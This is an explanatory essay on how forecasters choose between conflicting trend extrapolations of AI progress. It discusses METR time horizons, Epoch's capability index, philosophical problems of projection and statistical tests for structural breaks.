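# Choosing Between Conflicting Trend Extrapolations in Technology and AI Forecasting

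## What extrapolated trends are and how they come into conflict

A trend is a lasting direction of change in a series of measurements over time. Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting that extends a trend beyond the last measurement. Engineers and economists have long extrapolated the density of computer chips, the price of solar panels and the size of populations, and AI researchers now do the same with the abilities of AI systems.

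*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to historical data and then extending it. According to the review, success depends on picking a suitable curve, and technology forecasting has no method that everyone accepts as best.

To fit a trend, a forecaster chooses a functional form and an estimation window. The functional form is the type of curve, such as a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped logistic curve. The estimation window is the stretch of past data to which the forecaster fits the curve. Two careful forecasters who choose differently can reach incompatible forecasts from the same history.

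### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On an ordinary chart, its curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale puts equal multiples at equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 8 to 16. On that scale, an exponentially growing quantity rises the same distance in each period and forms a straight line.

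If a quantity starts at y₀ and has doubling time d, its value after time t is y = y₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a shorter doubling time means a steeper line.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts a seven-month doubling time to about 3.3x a year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling about every five months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so doubling times that look close together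 can lead to very different forecasts.

### How researchers measure AI progress

Much of the argument about the pace of AI rests on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it in three stages. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task. Then, for each system, they fitted a curve to the chance of success:

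p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameters h and β are estimated separately for each system. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which the system succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date and found that h doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

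A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it is not the time an AI system can work unattended. The human completion times used to measure difficulty come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR has too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons well, and it calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

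The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score, using a method that goes back to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A single benchmark stops being useful once the best systems score near 100%, so Epoch AI links 41 of them through systems that have been tested on several. According to Epoch AI, a system's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch estimates all these values together and reports C as the index. The formula resembles METR's, but difficulty is estimated from the data rather than from how long tasks take humans. Raising a system's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and about 13 on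 ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21.

The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores carry meaning. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. When the index began, Epoch AI observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship holds, a straight line on the ECI's ordinary scale would mean exponential growth in time horizon.

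Effective compute is a measure of inputs that adjusts training computation for better algorithms and data. If a new technique lets developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation, each unit now counts as three. Researchers estimate the adjustment by comparing how much computation older and newer systems needed for the same benchmark results. These estimates are imprecise, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10x efficiency gain per year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. Multiplying this by 5x annual growth in computation would give about 50x annual growth in effective compute, with a range from 10x to 250x.

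Finally, revenue figures come from company statements and press reports, and are often annualised from a recent month or quarter. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers revenue to benchmarks because it is the hardest measure to game, since customers have to pay.

### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict arises when forecasters fit trends to different periods of the same data series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and reported three doubling times for the same measure.

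| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17x |

The 2019 figure relies on older estimates for the earliest systems, and METR corrected a statistical error in its measurements that March, so the numbers are better as an illustration than as current rates. Each of the three rates can be accurate for its own period, and they conflict only when someone projects them forward. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading system in that release, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth at these rates would raise that to about 19, 37 or 93 hours. Forecasters have long disagreed about which window deserves the most trust.

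Suppose the best system has a 16-hour time horizon in December 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time human work. That requires six doublings. At seven months per doubling, it would take 42 months, until June 2030, while at 3.6 months per doubling it would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028.

The starting point affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. If the true horizon today were 8 hours, the forecaster would need one more doubling, which would add 7 months to the slow forecast or 3.6 months to the fast one. Switching to the other doubling time moves the forecast date by about 20 months.

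Forecasters who agree on the window and the recent growth rate can still disagree just as much if they fit different curves to the same series. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. With the same 16-hour horizon and a seven-month doubling time, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours reaches about 510 hours after 42 months, half the exponential figure. Yet over the 28 months before today, the two curves differ by less than 2%. Time-horizon measurements are far too imprecise to reveal such a gap. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small changes in early data can move the ceiling enormously. Other forecasters fit superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

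Forecasters can also choose different measures of the same thing. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for systems from 2024. Both are used to measure the ability to do software work, but the first rate implies growth of about 37x a year and the second about 6x. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates for SWE-bench understate how long its easier tasks take people, which would make the trend steeper.

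Trends can agree on direction and still conflict on size and timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a speed-up of about 90%. In METR's time horizons, it found a speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. Measures can also differ in level. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long.

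The last kind of conflict is between trends in quantities linked by arithmetic, such as a total and its parts. The combined revenue of leading AI companies looked close to a straight line on Todd's logarithmic chart, but it grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in the part of 2026 that Todd covered. OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x. If two companies start with equal sales and one grows 3.5x a year while the other grows 10x, their total grows 6.8x in the first year, 8.3x in the second and 9.3x in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of it. A forecaster therefore can't extend all three trends as straight lines, because either the total's growth speeds up or at least one company leaves its trend.

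### When a disagreement is only noise

Two forecasts truly conflict when they predict the same quantity at the same date and their error ranges don't overlap. Otherwise, they may be two noisy estimates of the same trend. For systems since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks (95% range 129 to 211) and 131 days with the new ones (107 to 161). A true value of 150 days would fall within both ranges.

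Checking whether the ranges overlap is only a first step, though. METR's ranges describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely different set of tasks, but the old and new sets share 155 tasks, some of them revised. An unusually easy or hard shared task shifts both estimates in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when the estimates are compared. A gap that is small relative to the two ranges can therefore still be real. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

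Shared errors also explain why researchers trust the slope of the time-horizon trend more than any point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

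These ranges cover only measurement error. Forecast error, the gap between a forecast and what later happens, can also come from a change in the trend itself. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, described one such case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that recent growth was faster and chose a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% range on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the forecast's own range, so even scoring the forecast takes judgement.

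### Ways of settling a conflict

Forecasters who face a real conflict have four main options. They can pick one trend and drop the others because it is more relevant to the question, more recent, a better fit or more accurate in past forecasts. They can average several trends, with equal or unequal weights, which statisticians call forecast combination. They can damp a trend by shrinking its projected growth rate, usually more for years further ahead. Or they can model whatever drives the trend and forecast that instead. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to cumulative production rather than to time. Forecasters can also use several of these methods together, such as by discarding one series as irrelevant, averaging the two that remain and damping the result.

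## Choosing which quantity to extrapolate

A forecaster has to decide what to plot before choosing an estimation window or a curve. For example, the software ability of AI systems could be measured by a benchmark score, a time horizon or the share of real jobs that a system finishes without help. Philosophers identified a general version of this problem long before anyone measured AI systems, and some of their answers resemble rules that forecasters use today.

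### Goodman's grue argument

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People reason from "every emerald examined so far is green" to "every emerald is green". Goodman asked what makes this step legitimate, and used an invented word to show that its form can't be the whole answer. Take some future date T. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. The argument runs as follows:

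1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before T, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If observed cases support a generalisation purely because of its form, they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as strongly as "all emeralds are green".
4. The two generalisations disagree about any emerald that nobody examines before T. One implies that it is green and the other that it is blue.
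5. Form alone therefore gives equal support to incompatible predictions, and something else has to decide between them.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as a fake property just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date.

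Trend data also fit more than one hypothesis. METR's measurements from 2019 to early 2025 fit the hypothesis that time horizons double every seven months, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that this doubling continues until the end of 2027 and horizons then never rise again. Nobody would propose the second hypothesis without a reason for the date, but a logistic curve with a high ceiling predicts a similar plateau, reached gradually. More data can rule out particular alternatives, but others will always remain.

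Goodman's own solution relied on how people had used the words in the past. In Goodman's sense, people project a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking only some of its cases. A predicate becomes entrenched as people project hypotheses that use it or other words for the same things. When two hypotheses both fit the evidence but conflict over unexamined cases, the one with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other. People have projected "green" far more often than "grue", so the "green" hypothesis overrides the "grue" one. Under a 1970 revision by Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, two conflicting hypotheses are both unfit to project if neither overrides the other.

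For AI, this rule would favour older measures, such as computation and cost, over the time horizon, which dates from 2025. It would help little in choosing between the time horizon and the equally new ECI.

Critics object that entrenchment only reflects which predictions people have habitually made, and a community could have spent centuries projecting the wrong things. Goodman largely accepted this, holding that inductive rules and inductive practice can only be justified by adjusting each to fit the other. New terms can inherit entrenchment from related older ones. But entrenchment doesn't help forecasters see when a measure that has worked well is about to fail. Processor clock speed was a well-entrenched measure of computing progress until the mid-2000s, when it levelled off near 4 gigahertz while the number of transistors on a chip kept climbing.

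In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Willard Van Orman Quine tried to explain why some habits deserve trust. He argued that projectible predicates pick out natural kinds, groups whose members really are alike. Humans are born with a sense of similarity, and natural selection removed many of the creatures whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions. This gives some reason to trust human judgement about the colour of fruit, but not about AI benchmarks, which played no part in human evolution.

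Quine also thought that science replaces inborn groupings with better ones, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. In AI forecasting, appealing to natural kinds therefore means asking for a theory. Someone who plots a set of tasks on one chart should be able to explain why the tasks belong together and why progress on some should carry over to the rest.

### The reference class problem

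Forecasters face a similar problem when they estimate a probability from past cases, because every case belongs to many classes with different success rates. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Cases in a narrower class are more similar to the one being forecast, but a class that is too narrow contains too few cases to give a reliable success rate.

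OpenAI's figures on its own AI agents show how this can go wrong. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Suppose a manager wants to know the chance that an agent will finish a complex three-hour inference coding job. If there are no statistics for exactly that kind of job, the manager has to choose between 46% and 25%, and neither class of task contains the other. Reichenbach recognised this difficulty. The two percentages don't determine the success rate for jobs in both classes, which could be above both or below both.

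In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that versions of the reference class problem arise in the classical, logical and propensity accounts of probability as well as in frequency theories. Theories that escape it, he argued, place so few constraints on probabilities that they give little guidance. His remedy was to treat conditional probability as basic. "The chance of success, given a task of two to four hours" and "the chance of success, given complex inference coding" are then different quantities, and both figures can be correct.

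That removes the contradiction, but the manager still has to decide which figure to act on. Similarly, METR's three doubling times are each correct for their own window, but a forecaster still has to choose which one to use.

### Equal steps on a scale

The same progress can be linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in hours. Calling progress "steady" therefore assumes that equal steps on the chosen scale represent equal amounts of progress.

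METR's method assumes that each doubling of human completion time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the logarithm of time in METR's formula with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the system's ability and β is how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. The function f converts human time into difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian estimated a single f for all 26 systems. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line. The estimated f is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in METR's collection are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones.

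The 50% horizon is the value of t at which f(log₂ t) equals α/β, so where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, and one unit elsewhere. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is a 15-fold rise, or 3.9 doublings, and takes about 0.8 units of ability. Another 15-fold rise, from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours, takes 3.9 units. A developer whose systems gained one unit a year would make the first rise in about nine months and the second in almost four years. On METR's chart, this steady progress would look like a burst followed by a slowdown.

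Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their curves predicted results better than the straight-line version on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges. The finding therefore matters more for the early part of the time-horizon trend than for recent systems.

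It also doesn't refute exponential growth, because the fit doesn't use release dates. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself and rescaled it, the points nearly matched those on METR's original chart. So METR's line may be a good measure of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The longest tasks in the collection take people about 30 hours. Beyond that, nobody has measured f, the relationship between time and difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays straight. A forecast of a six-month horizon therefore has to extrapolate f as well as the trend in ability.

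### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

A popular rule for choosing among measures is to use the one closest to the outcome that matters. To predict when AI will automate AI research, for example, a forecaster following this rule would look at how AI systems perform on real research work. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Naam estimated that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Horizons from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long.

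Those ratios of 33 and 41 use benchmark estimates for matching models. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best systems on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those multiples imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's study of how its staff use AI agents. It covers research tasks that staff delegated to agents, grouped by how long they would take a person. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. Google's data come from its documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon. Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was not significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, though it was automating some components.

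The first two rows below give OpenAI's success rates, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to those rates, assuming every task in a band took the same time, either 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
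| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the implied horizon doubled about every five months, which is well within the range of the benchmark trends. At 80%, it rose by less than a third in seven months. The two growth rates differ because success nearly tripled on the longer tasks but only doubled on the shorter ones, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% estimates are fragile because they extend that curve far below two hours, but they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses, the same internal data can therefore support the view that progress on real work is keeping pace with benchmarks or that it is falling behind.

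OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period. The Rundown AI noted that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. The measured improvement could also understate the models' progress if researchers handed over harder work as they came to trust their agents.

Several things could explain the gap in level. Naam emphasises that benchmark builders prefer tasks a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, a task that takes them two hours could count as ten hours or more on METR's scale.

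Critics of Naam's comparison also pointed to impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing or the idea was flawed. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success fell with task length as it typically does on METR's tasks, this would cut the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to about two-thirds. The 80% horizon would also stall as agents improved, because their overall success rate would be approaching a ceiling of 85%.

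If human times and impossible tasks each contributed a factor of five, together they would contribute a factor of 25, which is most of the 33-fold gap. No one has published a measurement of either effect at OpenAI, so this shows only that the gap could be large without real-world ability being 33 times worse. The benchmark figure is also uncertain, because Naam inferred it from ECI scores.

The forecast depends most on whether the gap is constant. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work reaches any given length about 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. If they double every seven months, the lag is about 35 months. But if the internal horizon grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing. Naam argues that this is happening, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. That is weak evidence for a lasting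 difference in growth, because it covers only four months and uses the success rate most sensitive to impossible tasks.

### Horizons for different kinds of task

METR had already compared growth rates across different kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It estimated time horizons from public results on nine benchmarks and made a separate estimate for Tesla's self-driving software. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as it does on its own tasks.

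Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months. The researchers found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

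The computer-use result shows a large gap in level but not in growth, and self-driving shows that growth rates can also differ. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, partly because developers can run and score them with little effort, and so can train on similar tasks. METR could not determine from the study whether this difference makes real-world horizons shorter by a constant factor or slows their growth.

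METR also found quantities that don't make sense to extrapolate as horizons. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% "video horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes. This would be a poor measure of ability, because a question about a long video may need no more reasoning than one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's model o1 could do it, although price might seem closer to economic value than time is. METR therefore treats a horizon as meaningful only when task length predicts success reasonably well, which is a modest, testable version of Quine's demand that the things on a chart belong together.

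Horizons vary widely even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That was about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only four times as long.

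The explanation is that when work is easy to check, developers can use the checks to train AI systems, and the systems can use them while they work. An agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so it can recover from most of its mistakes. When a task depends on judgement that is hard to check, an early mistake can spoil the whole job.

Greenblatt's evidence includes experiments with agents on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a difficult AI research task whose results were easy to check, they made only as much progress as a person would in a few days to just over a week, because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. Greenblatt didn't disclose the software projects, and the estimates of human time are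 his own, but the difference between the software and research results is too large to attribute to small errors in those estimates.

By contrast, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only a half or a third as long as those on METR's tasks. OpenAI's March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, while METR had recently measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the bottom of METR's range for that model, 5.3 hours, is about six times as long as OpenAI's figure. The comparison is loose because Claude is Anthropic's model, but it suggests that the gap is larger than Greenblatt estimated for the tasks OpenAI's staff delegate.

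METR is trying to bring its benchmark closer to real work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

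Using the closest measure therefore involves Reichenbach's trade-off. Internal task data are closer to the automation of AI research than METR's benchmark is, but OpenAI's published comparison covers only seven months, during which the mix of tasks changed. METR's series goes back to 2019. A forecaster can use the internal data to estimate where AI systems stand today and the longer series to estimate how fast they improve, if the gap between the two measures stays roughly constant.

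### What a point on the line means

Even a perfect forecast of a measure may not tell people what they want to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a trend line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they point out that people usually want to know what happens in the world when the line reaches a certain height.

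Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers can plot it as a straight line and extend it. But nobody could have worked out beforehand how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. People had to build the model and let it play. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows where on such a graph an AI system becomes able to kill everyone, so extending the line can't show when that would happen.

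Forecasters can calibrate a measure against observed use. For several models, they can record the benchmark score and the share of real tasks completed, then fit a curve that links the two. They can then extend the long benchmark trend and use the curve to convert projected scores into expected success rates on real work. The same method works with other outcomes, such as revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

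Calibration still requires a choice of outcome, and the candidates grow at very different rates. OpenAI reported that the running time of its agents had grown elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI pointed out that running time measures activity and is a weak indicator of quality. Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. Curves calibrated to these outcomes would give different forecasts of how soon AI will take over research.

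Calibration works best for gradual outcomes close to levels people have already seen. A forecaster can use success rates of 23% and 46% to make a reasonable guess about when agents will reach 60%. The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares still applies fully to events that have never happened, such as an AI system running an entire research programme without people. A forecaster has no past cases of such events to calibrate against and has to argue from a theory of which abilities they require.

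## Recent trend or long-run trend

After choosing a measure, forecasters still have to decide how much of its history to use. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, using systems from 2019 to early 2025. Its November 2026 estimate was 3.6 months. Fitting a line to the whole series gives a precise growth rate that may be out of date, while fitting one to only the last year gives a current rate that one or two unusual systems can distort.

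### The trade-off between noise and bias

Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, using n systems released at an even pace over a window of L years. If σ is the typical distance between a measurement and the trend, the typical error in the fitted slope is about

σ × √(12/n) ÷ L

Doubling the length of the window doubles both the number of systems, n, and the time they span, L, which cuts the error to just over a third of its original value.

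A long window becomes a problem if the growth rate changed partway through it, because the fitted slope is then a weighted average of the old and new rates. If a share c of the window falls before the change, the old rate gets a weight of 3c² − 2c³, which is 16% when c is one-quarter and 93% when c is five-sixths.

In this example, a horizon doubled every seven months until a year ago and has doubled every four months since, so the true current rate is 3 doublings a year. Developers release eight systems a year, and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. The errors below are in doublings per year, and the last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two.

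| Window | Error from noise | Error from outdated data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 16 months | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 24 months | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 72 months | 0.04 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The 16-month window does better than the 12-month one, even though four of its months come from before the change. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They showed that keeping some of the data from before a structural break can lower a forecast's expected squared error. The standard practice had been to discard all of it.

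In their simplest case, a forecaster predicts y from a single variable x, and the coefficient linking the two changes from β₁ to β₂ at the break. The forecaster uses v₁ observations from before the break and v₂ from after it, or v in total. The expected squared error is

σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × v₁(v₁ + 2) / (v(v + 2)) + σ² / (v − 2)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and ω² is the variance of x. No choice of window can reduce the first term. The middle term is the bias from outdated data, and the last is the error from having few observations. As v₁ rises, the bias grows and the error from having few observations shrinks. Old data are therefore most useful when the break is small, the noise is large and there are few observations since the break. Pesaran and Timmermann also found that old data help more if the noise increased at the break. If the break is very large, or the old data are much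 noisier than the new, the forecaster should drop the old data.

These conditions conflict for METR's series. The period of faster growth is short, and its latest measurements are noisy. The top of METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with less than three times for OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. Both are reasons to keep some older data. But a fall in the doubling time from seven months to under four is a large break, so a forecaster who uses data from 2019 onwards will probably do worse than one who starts slightly before the change.

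### Testing for a structural break

So far the forecaster has known when the break happened. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this situation in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the suspected date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

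F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of observations. The 2 and the 4 appear because each line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A large F is evidence of a break.

Forecasters usually don't know in advance when a trend might have changed, so they look at the chart and test the date where it seems to bend. This makes a false alarm much more likely. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Donald Andrews and other statisticians have worked out stricter thresholds for forecasters who search for the date.

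The Cusum test, from 1975, does not require the forecaster to name a break date. It adds up the errors of successive one-step forecasts. If the trend is stable, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, but after a break they accumulate in one direction. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, proposed running the test in reverse, starting with the newest observation and working back until the errors begin to accumulate. That point shows how far back the current trend reaches.

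Searching for the break date also exaggerates the size of the break. The date that seems to start the fastest growth is likely to be one when systems released around then happened to score low and later ones happened to score high, so the growth rate estimated from that date onwards will on average be too high. The best check is data that arrived after someone proposed the break, because nobody could have used it to choose the date.

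Forecasters can also avoid choosing a single window. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, either equally or with more weight on windows whose recent forecasts were accurate. They expect averaging to work better when breaks are small, and a single well-chosen window to work better when a break is large and clear. METR's three January 2026 windows start in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and averaging their growth rates equally gives a doubling time of about 125 days.

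### METR's successive estimates

When Kwa and colleagues published the first time-horizon estimate in March 2025, they noted that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024. Only six data points supported the faster rate. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two or three observations for each parameter, which means four to six for a straight line, so the evidence was close to the minimum.

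The speed-up suggested by six data points continued in later data that was not used to identify it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system in the original study, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

These two systems also help with a problem that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. The best systems crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, which would steepen any trend line starting in 2023 or 2024. But growth from 60 to 320 minutes, entirely above that range, was also fast.

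METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR was largely re-scoring systems it had already tested, so most of the change came from new tasks rather than new systems. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the horizons of two older systems, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising those of the newer GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR also moved to new testing software, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

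The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the revised points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

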